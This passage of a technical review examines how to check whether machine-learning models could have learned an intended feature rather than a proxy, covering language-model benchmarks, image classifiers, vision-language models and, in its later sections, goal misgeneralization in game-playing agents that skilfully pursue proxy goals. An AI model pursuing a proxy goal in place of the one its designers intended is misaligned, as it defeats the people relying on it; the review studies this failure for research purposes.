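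They kept the control tasks but not the pass criterion. The headline MSGS score is the plain average of all 11 tasks, so it adds a measure of what a model can learn to a measure of what it prefers. A model that learned all five features perfectly and always chose the surface rule would score −0.09, slightly worse than one that guessed on everything. The averages for the six ambiguous tasks alone look quite different from the headline scores:

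| Model | Headline MSGS score | Ambiguous tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualizer | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| ELC-BERT | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| BootBERT | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| Llama 2, with full pretraining | 0.26 | −0.24 |
| RoBERTa-base, with full pretraining | 0.24 | −0.37 |

The last three models have positive headline scores but favour surface features. Calculating from the two columns, these five models average between about 0.87 and 0.99 on the control tasks, which raises their headline scores. Even an average of 0.87 can include a failed task, since four perfect scores and a 0.35 would produce it.

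Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues print the scores for each ambiguous task but not for the control tasks. However, the organisers put the scores for every task online, so readers can apply the criterion themselves. Momen (2024), in *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models*, plotted the ambiguous and control tasks separately for the 118 models in one track, and found the combined score hard to interpret because it mixes the two.

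*Mini Minds* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2023) does report scores on both the unambiguous and the ambiguous tasks. Its table covers the team's two entries, Bebeshka and Zlata, and the organisers' three baseline models, all pretrained on 10 million words. None of the five models reached 0.7 on the control construction. Applying the original criterion to the table would leave only 12 of the 30 scores on ambiguous tasks.

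Two similar scores in that table need different interpretations because the models performed differently on the control tasks. The RoBERTa baseline scored −0.99 when the choice was between the form of the main verb and the presence of "the". It had scored 0.98 and 1.00 on the two relevant control tasks, so it could have used either feature, and the −0.99 suggests a strong surface preference. Bebeshka scored −0.95 when the choice was between the control construction and the presence of "the". That score is not evidence of a preference, because Bebeshka had scored 1.00 on "the" but only 0.13 on the control construction.

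The leaderboard scores also seem generous. *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023) describes ELC-BERT, which won two of the three tracks. Over repeated runs, its linguistic bias averaged −0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.10 on the official ambiguous tasks. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (Samuel, 2023) reports −0.68 for BootBERT over 15 runs, compared with −0.22. Samuel notes that the official set-up used the same sentences for validation and testing. Entrants could also change the training settings, so a team that tuned them on those sentences could get an inflated score.

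The BabyLM competition soon dropped MSGS. It is absent from the 2024 evaluation tasks listed in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) and from the 2026 set described in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

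## Image classifiers trained without the misleading feature

Researchers have to design sentence templates carefully to stop a proxy from predicting the label, but they can often delete a proxy from an image by removing the colour or cutting the object out of its background. They then train the same kind of network on what is left. This has produced some very clear learnability checks. But deleting a feature also changes the task, and in at least one case the result would have been misleading.

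### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, used it to build Colored MNIST, a two-class task in which colour is a proxy for the digit's shape. They prepared each image in three steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get a preliminary label of 0, and digits 5 to 9 get a 1.
2. A weighted coin flips this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which counts in both training and testing.
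3. The final label sets the colour, red for 1 and green for 0, with some exceptions. The exceptions make up 20% of one half of the training data, 10% of the other half and 90% of the test.

| Rule | Correct in first half of training | Correct in second half | Correct in shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A rule that ignores colour can't be expected to score above 75%, however well it reads digits. It can use only the shape, and labels are flipped at random regardless of shape, so any digit's final label matches its preliminary one with a probability of 0.75. Always giving the preliminary label is therefore right 75% of the time, always giving the opposite is right 25% of the time, and any mixture of the two falls in between.

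The noise also makes colour the better guide in training, where colour matches 85% of the labels and shape matches 75%. Even when the two conflict, colour is more likely to be right. Unlike the red squares, then, these data are not ambiguous, and a learner that pools them should choose colour. The only hint that colour is unreliable is that it matches the labels more often in one half of the data than in the other.

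Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimization, uses this hint. It trains the network to minimise

$$\sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's output, $R^e$ is its average error on half $e$ of the training data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty measures how much the error on each half would change if all the outputs were slightly larger or smaller. The outputs are log-odds, so the best size for a network that goes by colour is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in the first half and $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ in the second. No single size suits both, and the network pays a penalty. For a network that goes by shape, the best size is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ in both halves.

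They compared this method with ordinary training, and also trained a network the ordinary way on greyscale versions of the images. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Training accuracy | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible colour-blind rule | 75% | 75% |

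A score of 17.1% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the first network was clearly relying on colour. A network that couldn't learn digits from such noisy labels would also have relied on colour, but the greyscale network came within 2 points of the cap with the same digits and equally noisy labels. The first network could therefore have learned to use shape, and it used colour because colour fitted the training data better.

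The greyscale score, rather than 100%, is also the right upper limit for judging the new method. The method's 66.9% is only about 6 points below what this kind of network achieves when the images have no misleading colour.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds the opposite control, a network that receives only the colour. It also reverses the task, making colour the intended rule and the digit the proxy. The method's weaknesses were more evident in the reversed task, which suggests that its success on the original task depended partly on which feature was the proxy.

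### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a benchmark in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each image is a photo of a bird pasted onto a photo of a land or water background. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

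The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network can therefore have high average accuracy and still do badly on the rare combinations of bird and background, so researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the network classifies worst.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained the same network on four versions of the training set. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested it on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

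| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The first row shows whether the network can learn to tell the types of bird apart. Kirichenko and colleagues started from the 95% version and replaced just enough backgrounds to break the link between background and type of bird. The network reached 91.9%, so an inability to learn the task does not explain the 73.8% or the 38.4%.

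Deleting the proxy can mislead, as the last row shows. The network trained on grey backgrounds scored only 75.2% on ordinary pictures, almost the same as the network trained on the confounded ones. It had never seen a real background in training, so it had no chance to learn to ignore one. Someone who used this score as the learnability check would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network can't learn to classify these birds. Its 95.5% on grey pictures would also be a misleading upper limit, because birds are easier to classify without a background. Breaking the correlation while keeping the backgrounds is the better check here.

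Colored MNIST avoids the first problem because the greyscale network's test images are greyscale too. It may still have the second, since the network never has to learn to ignore colour.

Deleting a feature can also leave a cue that the network responds to. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues used images whose top half was a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half was a harder picture, such as a car or a truck. The bottom half determined the label and the top half was the proxy. Even with the top half blacked out, the network could still be using it, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0 and so looks more like an empty half.

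### Retraining only the last layer

The balanced training set shows that the network can learn to classify the birds. It doesn't show whether the network trained on confounded data had already learned to recognise them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a method they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the network as usual on the confounded training set.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest. For each picture, the frozen part produces a list of numbers, called features.
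3. Select pictures from the validation set, with equal numbers of all four combinations, so that the background doesn't predict the bird.
4. Fit a new last layer to these pictures by logistic regression. This layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and a penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Repeat this with ten random balanced selections and average the weights.
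5. Compare the original network and the one with the new last layer on the same test pictures.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Mean accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. This drop is expected when a network stops using a background that usually predicts the correct label.

If the researchers had retrained the whole network, it might have learned to recognise the birds only then. Frozen layers can't learn anything new, so the information that the new last layer used was already in the confounded network, which had given it too little weight. Warstadt and colleagues likewise found that language models can represent a feature without preferring it.

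Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the experiment and reported all four groups. The two rare combinations improved and the two common ones got slightly worse:

| Group | Original network | With a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
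| Waterbirds on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of the data used to retrain the last layer and found that the improvement came mainly from better balance. When those data were as unbalanced as the training set, the new layer was no better than the old one. They also note that some Waterbirds labels are known to be wrong, so even a perfect classifier would not score 100%.

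The method can work on fully confounded data too. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on a version of coloured MNIST with five classes and five colours, and varied how often the colour matched the class:

| Colour matches the class in training | Original worst-group accuracy | With a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | Not tested |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
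| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The top row gives the upper bound, using images that keep their colours. A network trained only on images with matching colours got every image in its worst group wrong, but a new last layer trained on its features reached 77.3%.

### Where the features came from

The good result on Waterbirds depends heavily on pretraining, so the network didn't necessarily learn its features for recognising birds from that dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to a network that had been pretrained on ImageNet but never trained on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy. Training on the confounded pictures added only about 4 points. Without pretraining, worst-group accuracy was 6.9% with the original last layer and 53.9% with a new one.

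They ran a similar control on the two-part images. They trained a network on the top halves alone, then fitted a new last layer to the full images. It reached 92.5% when the bottom half was a handwritten 7 or 9, 92.1% when it was a coat or a dress, and 61.4% when it was a car or a truck. Features learned for one task can evidently be useful for another.

For networks trained on two-part images whose halves always matched, a new last layer reached 99% accuracy with the digits, clearly better than the control. With the clothes and the vehicles, it did about as well as the control, so those scores are no evidence that the network learned anything about the bottom half during training. When the halves matched only 95% or 99% of the time, the new last layer beat the control on all three kinds of image.

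This partly reconciles the results with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks represented shape less well than an equally predictive colour. A perfect correlation can keep a network from learning the harder feature, but a few exceptions may be enough for the network to learn it.

Retraining every layer takes more data. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the whole network from scratch on the small balanced set, it reached a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6%, which would clearly fail a learnability check. But the same architecture reached 91.9% with pretraining and a full-sized balanced training set, so the failure is due more to the small dataset and lack of pretraining than to the architecture.

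### What a linear readout can miss

The new last layer can only weight the existing features and add them up. If one feature responds to both the intended cue and the proxy, the new layer can't use that feature for the cue without also using the proxy.

Le and colleagues found such features in a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training data, nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and no malignant case did. A new last layer improved accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But some of the features the new layer relied on responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, so the network may still be using the patch. This evidence comes from heat maps of what each feature responds to, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate.

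A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the features may lack the information or may contain it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) makes this point about its probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. When a probe does no better than one trained on shuffled labels, that shows only that this probe recovered little. Researchers can also try a more flexible probe. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), a nonlinear probe beat the linear one by at most 0.02, so the linear probe missed very little that the nonlinear one could find.

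Probes can also be wrong in the other direction, by relying on a proxy of their own. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, allow for both kinds of error. They studied vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, and asked how often a wrong answer about an object's colour, material or shape came from a model that had encoded the right one. If $\mu$ is that share of the errors, then

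$$\mu \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds no evidence} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{probe finds no evidence after blurring} \mid \text{error})}$$

One can estimate how often the probe would find nothing if the evidence were truly missing by blurring or partly covering the object and measuring how often the probe then finds nothing. The bound holds only if this estimate isn't too high, which is an assumption about the probe.

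An estimated 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors (lower bound 77.5%) and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's (lower bound 61.0%) occurred even though the model had encoded the evidence. Increasing the models' attention to the object in question corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it hadn't, which suggests that the probe was measuring something real.

### Fine-tuning on SpuriVerse

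Nobody can retrain a large vision-language model from scratch without a particular proxy, and its training data contain too many proxies to list. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead started from a model's mistakes. They collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly, out of 55,911 in four existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out 194 mistakes that seemed to come from a misleading cue, such as concluding that someone walking with ski poles is skiing.

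For each question, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question only if at least one of three models scored 30 or more points higher without the cue. This filter left 124 original questions, each with ten synthetic images that contain the cue. For each of these questions, at least one model could often find the answer without the cue.

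None of the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above 37.9% on the original questions, which is below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, they scored between 64% and 85%. Misleading backgrounds remain a concern in newer models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B made fewer errors of this kind after training designed to remove the misleading associations.

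Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, on some types of misleading cue and tested them on others. "Hard" in the table means the original SpuriVerse questions with types of cue the model had not been fine-tuned on.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, hard | Qwen, ordinary | Llama, hard | Llama, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
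| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original hard questions | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic hard questions | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Synthetic hard and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Fine-tuning on the synthetic questions more than doubled Qwen's score on unfamiliar cues but lowered its score on ordinary questions by 14 points. Llama's score rose 38 points on unfamiliar cues and fell almost 17 on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to attend to the whole scene, and that they had needed their shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions.

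A less flattering explanation is that the models may have learned to reject whatever answer the scene most strongly suggests. The synthetic questions allow this because they are still confounded, with the obvious cue always pointing to a wrong answer. This strategy would work on new hard questions but fail on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right. The mixed training set is closer to a proper learnability check, since the cue is sometimes helpful and sometimes not. It produced smaller gains, about 30 points for each model, but also smaller losses.

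The position of the correct answer may be another proxy. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, found that the correct answer in SpuriVerse is option B more than 60% of the time. Unless the options were shuffled before fine-tuning, a model could learn to favour B and improve substantially on the held-out questions without getting better at using the image. The held-out set also has only about 25 questions (a fifth of 124), so each one changes the accuracy of a single run by about 4 percentage points.

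There is also evidence that the models can do better without this fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found that warning Qwen about misleading features, and asking it to describe them before answering, raised its score on the original questions from 37.9% to 51.6%. Its score on ordinary questions also rose slightly.

Ye and colleagues shuffled the answer options and kept the vision model frozen, much as Kirichenko and colleagues froze everything below the last layer. A separate language model, which couldn't see the image, asked the vision model simple questions and worked out the answer from its replies. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.5% on SpuriVerse when it answered directly, while the combined system scored 53.8% when Qwen supplied the facts to a trained language model. Qwen must have been able to report the relevant facts for many of the questions it got wrong, although the language model also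 contributed reasoning. When people examined 100 of the combined system's remaining errors on SpuriVerse and two other benchmarks, they attributed 56 to the vision model, which had either misread the image or refused a question it should have answered.

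## Game-playing agents trained with the goal in varied places

An image classifier that relies on a proxy gives wrong labels, but a game-playing agent can fail in more complex ways. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error to make a long series of moves that earn reward. When the game changes, the agent may play badly, or it may play as skilfully as before but pursue a proxy goal instead of the intended one. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralization.

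Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed both a capability failure and a goal failure in one game. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. In training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The capability failure occurred when the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. The goal failure occurred when they paired the agent with a bot that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed the bot expertly around the obstacles and scored far worse than random play.

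### Capable of what?

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two conditions. The agent earns little reward in the test, and its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like an unoptimised routine. Formally,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the path the agent takes, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of that path averaged over agents with many possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability averaged over "devices", which are policies that aren't optimised for anything. They tried this out on artificial paths in a small grid. A path that went straight to the goal's old position was far more probable under the agent average, so it counted as goal-directed. A path that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorised route did not.

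This definition separates skilful failures from clumsy ones. But an agent that can recognise only one kind of target could satisfy it by going skilfully to that target, even if it could not learn the intended goal. Shah and colleagues' definition excludes that case by requiring the model to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. They provisionally take this to mean that someone could quickly tune the model to achieve the goal. That is close to a learnability check, except that the tuning starts from the failed model rather than the original starting point.

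The paper gives no direct evidence that the agent in the sphere game can learn the intended rule. It mentions a proposal to train with a wider range of partners but reports no agent trained that way, so we don't know whether this agent can learn when to stop following a bad partner.

Their Monster Gridworld does include a proper check. The agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense then. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step tests, at the expense of apples, even after the monsters were gone. Agents of the same design trained on 200-step episodes collected more apples and fewer shields, and agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to them. Every group trained for at least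 3 billion steps, until performance levelled off, so too little training doesn't explain the difference.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a game that existing algorithms could learn to play almost perfectly, given enough levels and training time. In that version the coin is always at the far right, so near-perfect play is no evidence that an agent can learn to find coins elsewhere.

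Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which always sat against the wall at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place, it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

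The experiment is still a standard illustration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, but a further test by Langosco and colleagues suggests that it had learned to go in a particular direction instead. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there.

To see how consistent the failure was, the researchers trained a series of agents, increasing the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. With a share of just 2%, the agents went for the coin much more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped further.

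The paper presents this series as a test of consistency, but it also serves as a learnability check. The agents differ in where the coins were during training, and those that had seen coins in varied places learned to collect them. This rules out the explanations that the original agent failed because its network couldn't recognise a coin in the middle of a level or because the training method couldn't teach it to stop for one. The 2% result is especially informative because going right still worked on at least 98% of the training levels. Like the results with small doses of disambiguating sentences in the language experiments, it also indicates how easily the learner stops relying on the proxy.

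Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of randomly placed coins. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere in the test levels.

A little variety isn't always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and these agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until it was quite large.

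### Deaths, misses and lucky pickups

An agent can miss the coin because it runs past it or because a monster kills it first. Langosco and colleagues counted these separately:

| Outcome | What happens | Where they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of capability | The agent dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end | Training levels, with the coin usually at the end |
| Goal misgeneralization | The agent misses the coin and reaches the end | Test levels, with the coin in a random place |

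The second count could mislead without the first. An agent that often died halfway through a level would rarely reach the end, so its rate of goal misgeneralization would be low even if it had not learned to pursue coins. However, the first count covers only deaths on the training levels, so it would not show whether an agent died more often on the test levels, perhaps while trying to reach a coin in an awkward spot.

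Conversely, an agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by working out how many coins an agent would collect if it treated them as invisible, which gives the rate of goal misgeneralization to expect from an agent that ignores coins. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end of the level had a slightly lower rate than this, so it may not have ignored them entirely. In Shah and colleagues' version, making the coin invisible left the original agent's reward almost unchanged.

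A raw score can misleadingly suggest partial success. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report that their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference is too large to be chance with so many levels, but they attribute it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. Testing the agent with an invisible coin therefore gives a better baseline, because it keeps that skill and removes only the sight of the coin.

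Armstrong and colleagues raised the score to 71.70% using a method owned by a company that employs some of them. They don't report results for an agent trained with real rewards on randomly placed coins, which would have given an upper limit for comparison. Without that, it's hard to say whether 71.70% is close to the best this learner can do or well below it.

### Could the maze agents see shapes?

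Langosco and colleagues also tested whether agents generalize by colour or by shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). This is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

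It is less clear that the agent in the maze experiment could have learned the intended goal, because its training mazes had only one object and it never had to tell a line from a gem. The CoinRun series does not show that it could, since recognising a coin in a new place is a different skill. A suitable check would be to train an agent in mazes that each contain a line and a gem, with both colours chosen at random, and reward only the line. The paper does not report this check.

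There is reason to doubt that the agent would have passed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the images the agent received. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent gets it, so in a maze 25 squares wide, each square is only two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When visible, each was between one and four coloured pixels, which is very little to recognise a shape from.

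The vanishing lines probably don't account for all of the 89%. Suppose an agent with no preference between the objects heads for an object if it is the only one visible, and picks at random if it can see both or neither. With the gem visible 80% of the time and the line 50%, it would choose the gem about 65% of the time. The real agent therefore seems to have favoured yellow things. But saying it preferred colour to shape assumes it could have used shape, which nobody had shown.

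### What over 1,000 retrained agents did

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version with 5 by 5 mazes, pure colours and no dead ends. Training took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. They tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes for every pair of objects.

They measured capability by the average number of steps to reach either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for a line stepped on an invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching one object first 80% of the time as a full preference.

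The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line and differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. But given a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. Most remained fully capable, so changing the seed alone could produce an equally skilful agent with a different goal.

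Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how computers store colour. Each picture consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and training does not favour either. An agent that relies on the red channel can detect a yellow gem but may miss a green line. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the green line to the yellow gem, although the relationship was only moderate ($R^2 = 0.56$ in mazes with black backgrounds).

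This explanation does not rule out some role for shape. A yellow gem also shows up in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel and reliably picks a green line over the gem is probably responding to the line's shape or size. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, which also suggests that it had learned something about lines. When 100 agents trained on a red line had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain.

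These are hints that some agents could make out shapes in the simplified mazes. They aren't a learnability check, because every agent still trained with a single object of a fixed colour. They also can't show what the 2022 agent could see, because objects take up far more pixels in a 5 by 5 maze.

Some of the variation between seeds was extreme. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A check or a main experiment with only one or two agents would very likely miss a case like that.

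Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference. They trained agents to find crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings in three colours. Their mazes were 8 by 8 squares and the pictures 128 by 128 pixels, so the shapes were much easier to see. Across the 12 agents that trained on only one goal object, shape tended to influence the choice of object more than colour did. An agent that follows shape to an object of a new colour can evidently perceive shape, so a preference for shape needs no separate check of that ability.

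Brown and Young also trained some agents with a second, worthless object in the maze. When this object is the same colour as the goal, only shape distinguishes the two, and the agent loses 0.1 points for each wasted step. Training scores from these mazes could show whether agents can learn to tell the objects apart by shape, which the original colour and shape experiment did not check.

### Distinguishing levels

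The CoinRun series raised the question of how many randomly placed coins are enough. To study this, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) defined precisely which levels matter and trained agents with a much wider range of shares of those levels, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

A mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching some cheese, which is the true goal $R$. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal, $\tilde{R}$. The mouse chooses its moves using a policy $\pi$, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the reward that policy can expect in level $\theta$ when the goal is $R$. $V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta)$ is the same quantity for the proxy goal. Later rewards count for slightly less, so short routes are best.

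A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{R}$ is also optimal for $R$. This is the case when the cheese is in the corner, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for $\tilde{R}$ falls short of the best possible true reward by more than $C$. For example, when the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse can maximize $\tilde{R}$ by running to the corner and staying there, without reaching the cheese. One such policy is enough, because another optimal policy for $\tilde{R}$ might pass over the cheese on its way to the corner, just as the CoinRun agent collected coins by accident.

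The share of distinguishing levels in training is $\alpha$, and the share in deployment, where the agent is eventually used, is $\beta$. The risk is greatest when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. In Langosco and colleagues' original experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.

### When the proxy is good enough for training

Real training rarely finds the best possible policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that it finds some policy whose average training reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem is that if

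$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

then at least one policy that meets this standard pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true reward there.

The proof constructs such a policy. Let $\pi_p$ pursue the proxy goal in every level, and choose it so that it loses more than $C$ in each distinguishing one. In the non-distinguishing training levels it loses nothing, by definition. In the others it loses at most 1 per level, because rewards can't exceed 1. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true goal, then

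$$V^R(\pi_p; \text{training}) \;\ge\; V^R(\pi^*; \text{training}) - \alpha \;\ge\; V^R(\pi^*; \text{training}) - \varepsilon$$

so $\pi_p$ is good enough for training to stop there. In deployment it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels, which gives the $\beta C$.

For example, if 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Training that only gets within 0.02 of the best average reward can therefore leave this behavior uncorrected.

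The theorem shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible under these conditions. An agent might still learn the true goal, depending on its architecture and training method. An $\alpha$ above $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee safety either, since a proxy policy that loses only a little on each distinguishing level may still be within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ in advance for a real training run, so the theorem can't predict the threshold for a particular game.

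### Thresholds of 1% and 10%

To find the thresholds by experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. They gave the agent a separate grid for each type of object, marking where those objects are. This means objects can't disappear when the picture shrinks, as they could in the colour and shape mazes.

They trained agents with $\alpha$ at 0%, between 0.001% and 10%, and at 100%. The standard training method, domain randomization, draws levels at random from the chosen mixture. They tested every agent on levels from the distinguishing generator.

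| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share at which standard training avoids the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |

The 2% that Langosco and colleagues used for CoinRun falls between these values, although they didn't try smaller shares. Evidently, no single share works for every game. A designer who used CoinRun's 2% in the game with the cheese in the corner would still get an agent that goes to the corner.

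The thresholds also depend on details of the set-up. In the dish game, the researchers gave the agent six identical grids showing the dish and one showing the cheese, to make it more likely to pursue the dish as a proxy. With only one grid for the dish, standard training was fairly robust even at small shares.

Longer training also helps somewhat. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of training in the dish game, misgeneralization gradually disappeared as standard training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should reduce $\varepsilon$. With still smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training didn't match what most of the regret-based methods described below achieved in 200 million.

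### The ceiling from agents trained at α = 1

The agents trained with $\alpha = 1$ are the learnability check. In the two cheese games, they trained only on levels with the cheese in a random open square, so they could not reliably find it by going to the corner or the dish. They had the same kind of network and the same number of training steps as the other agents.

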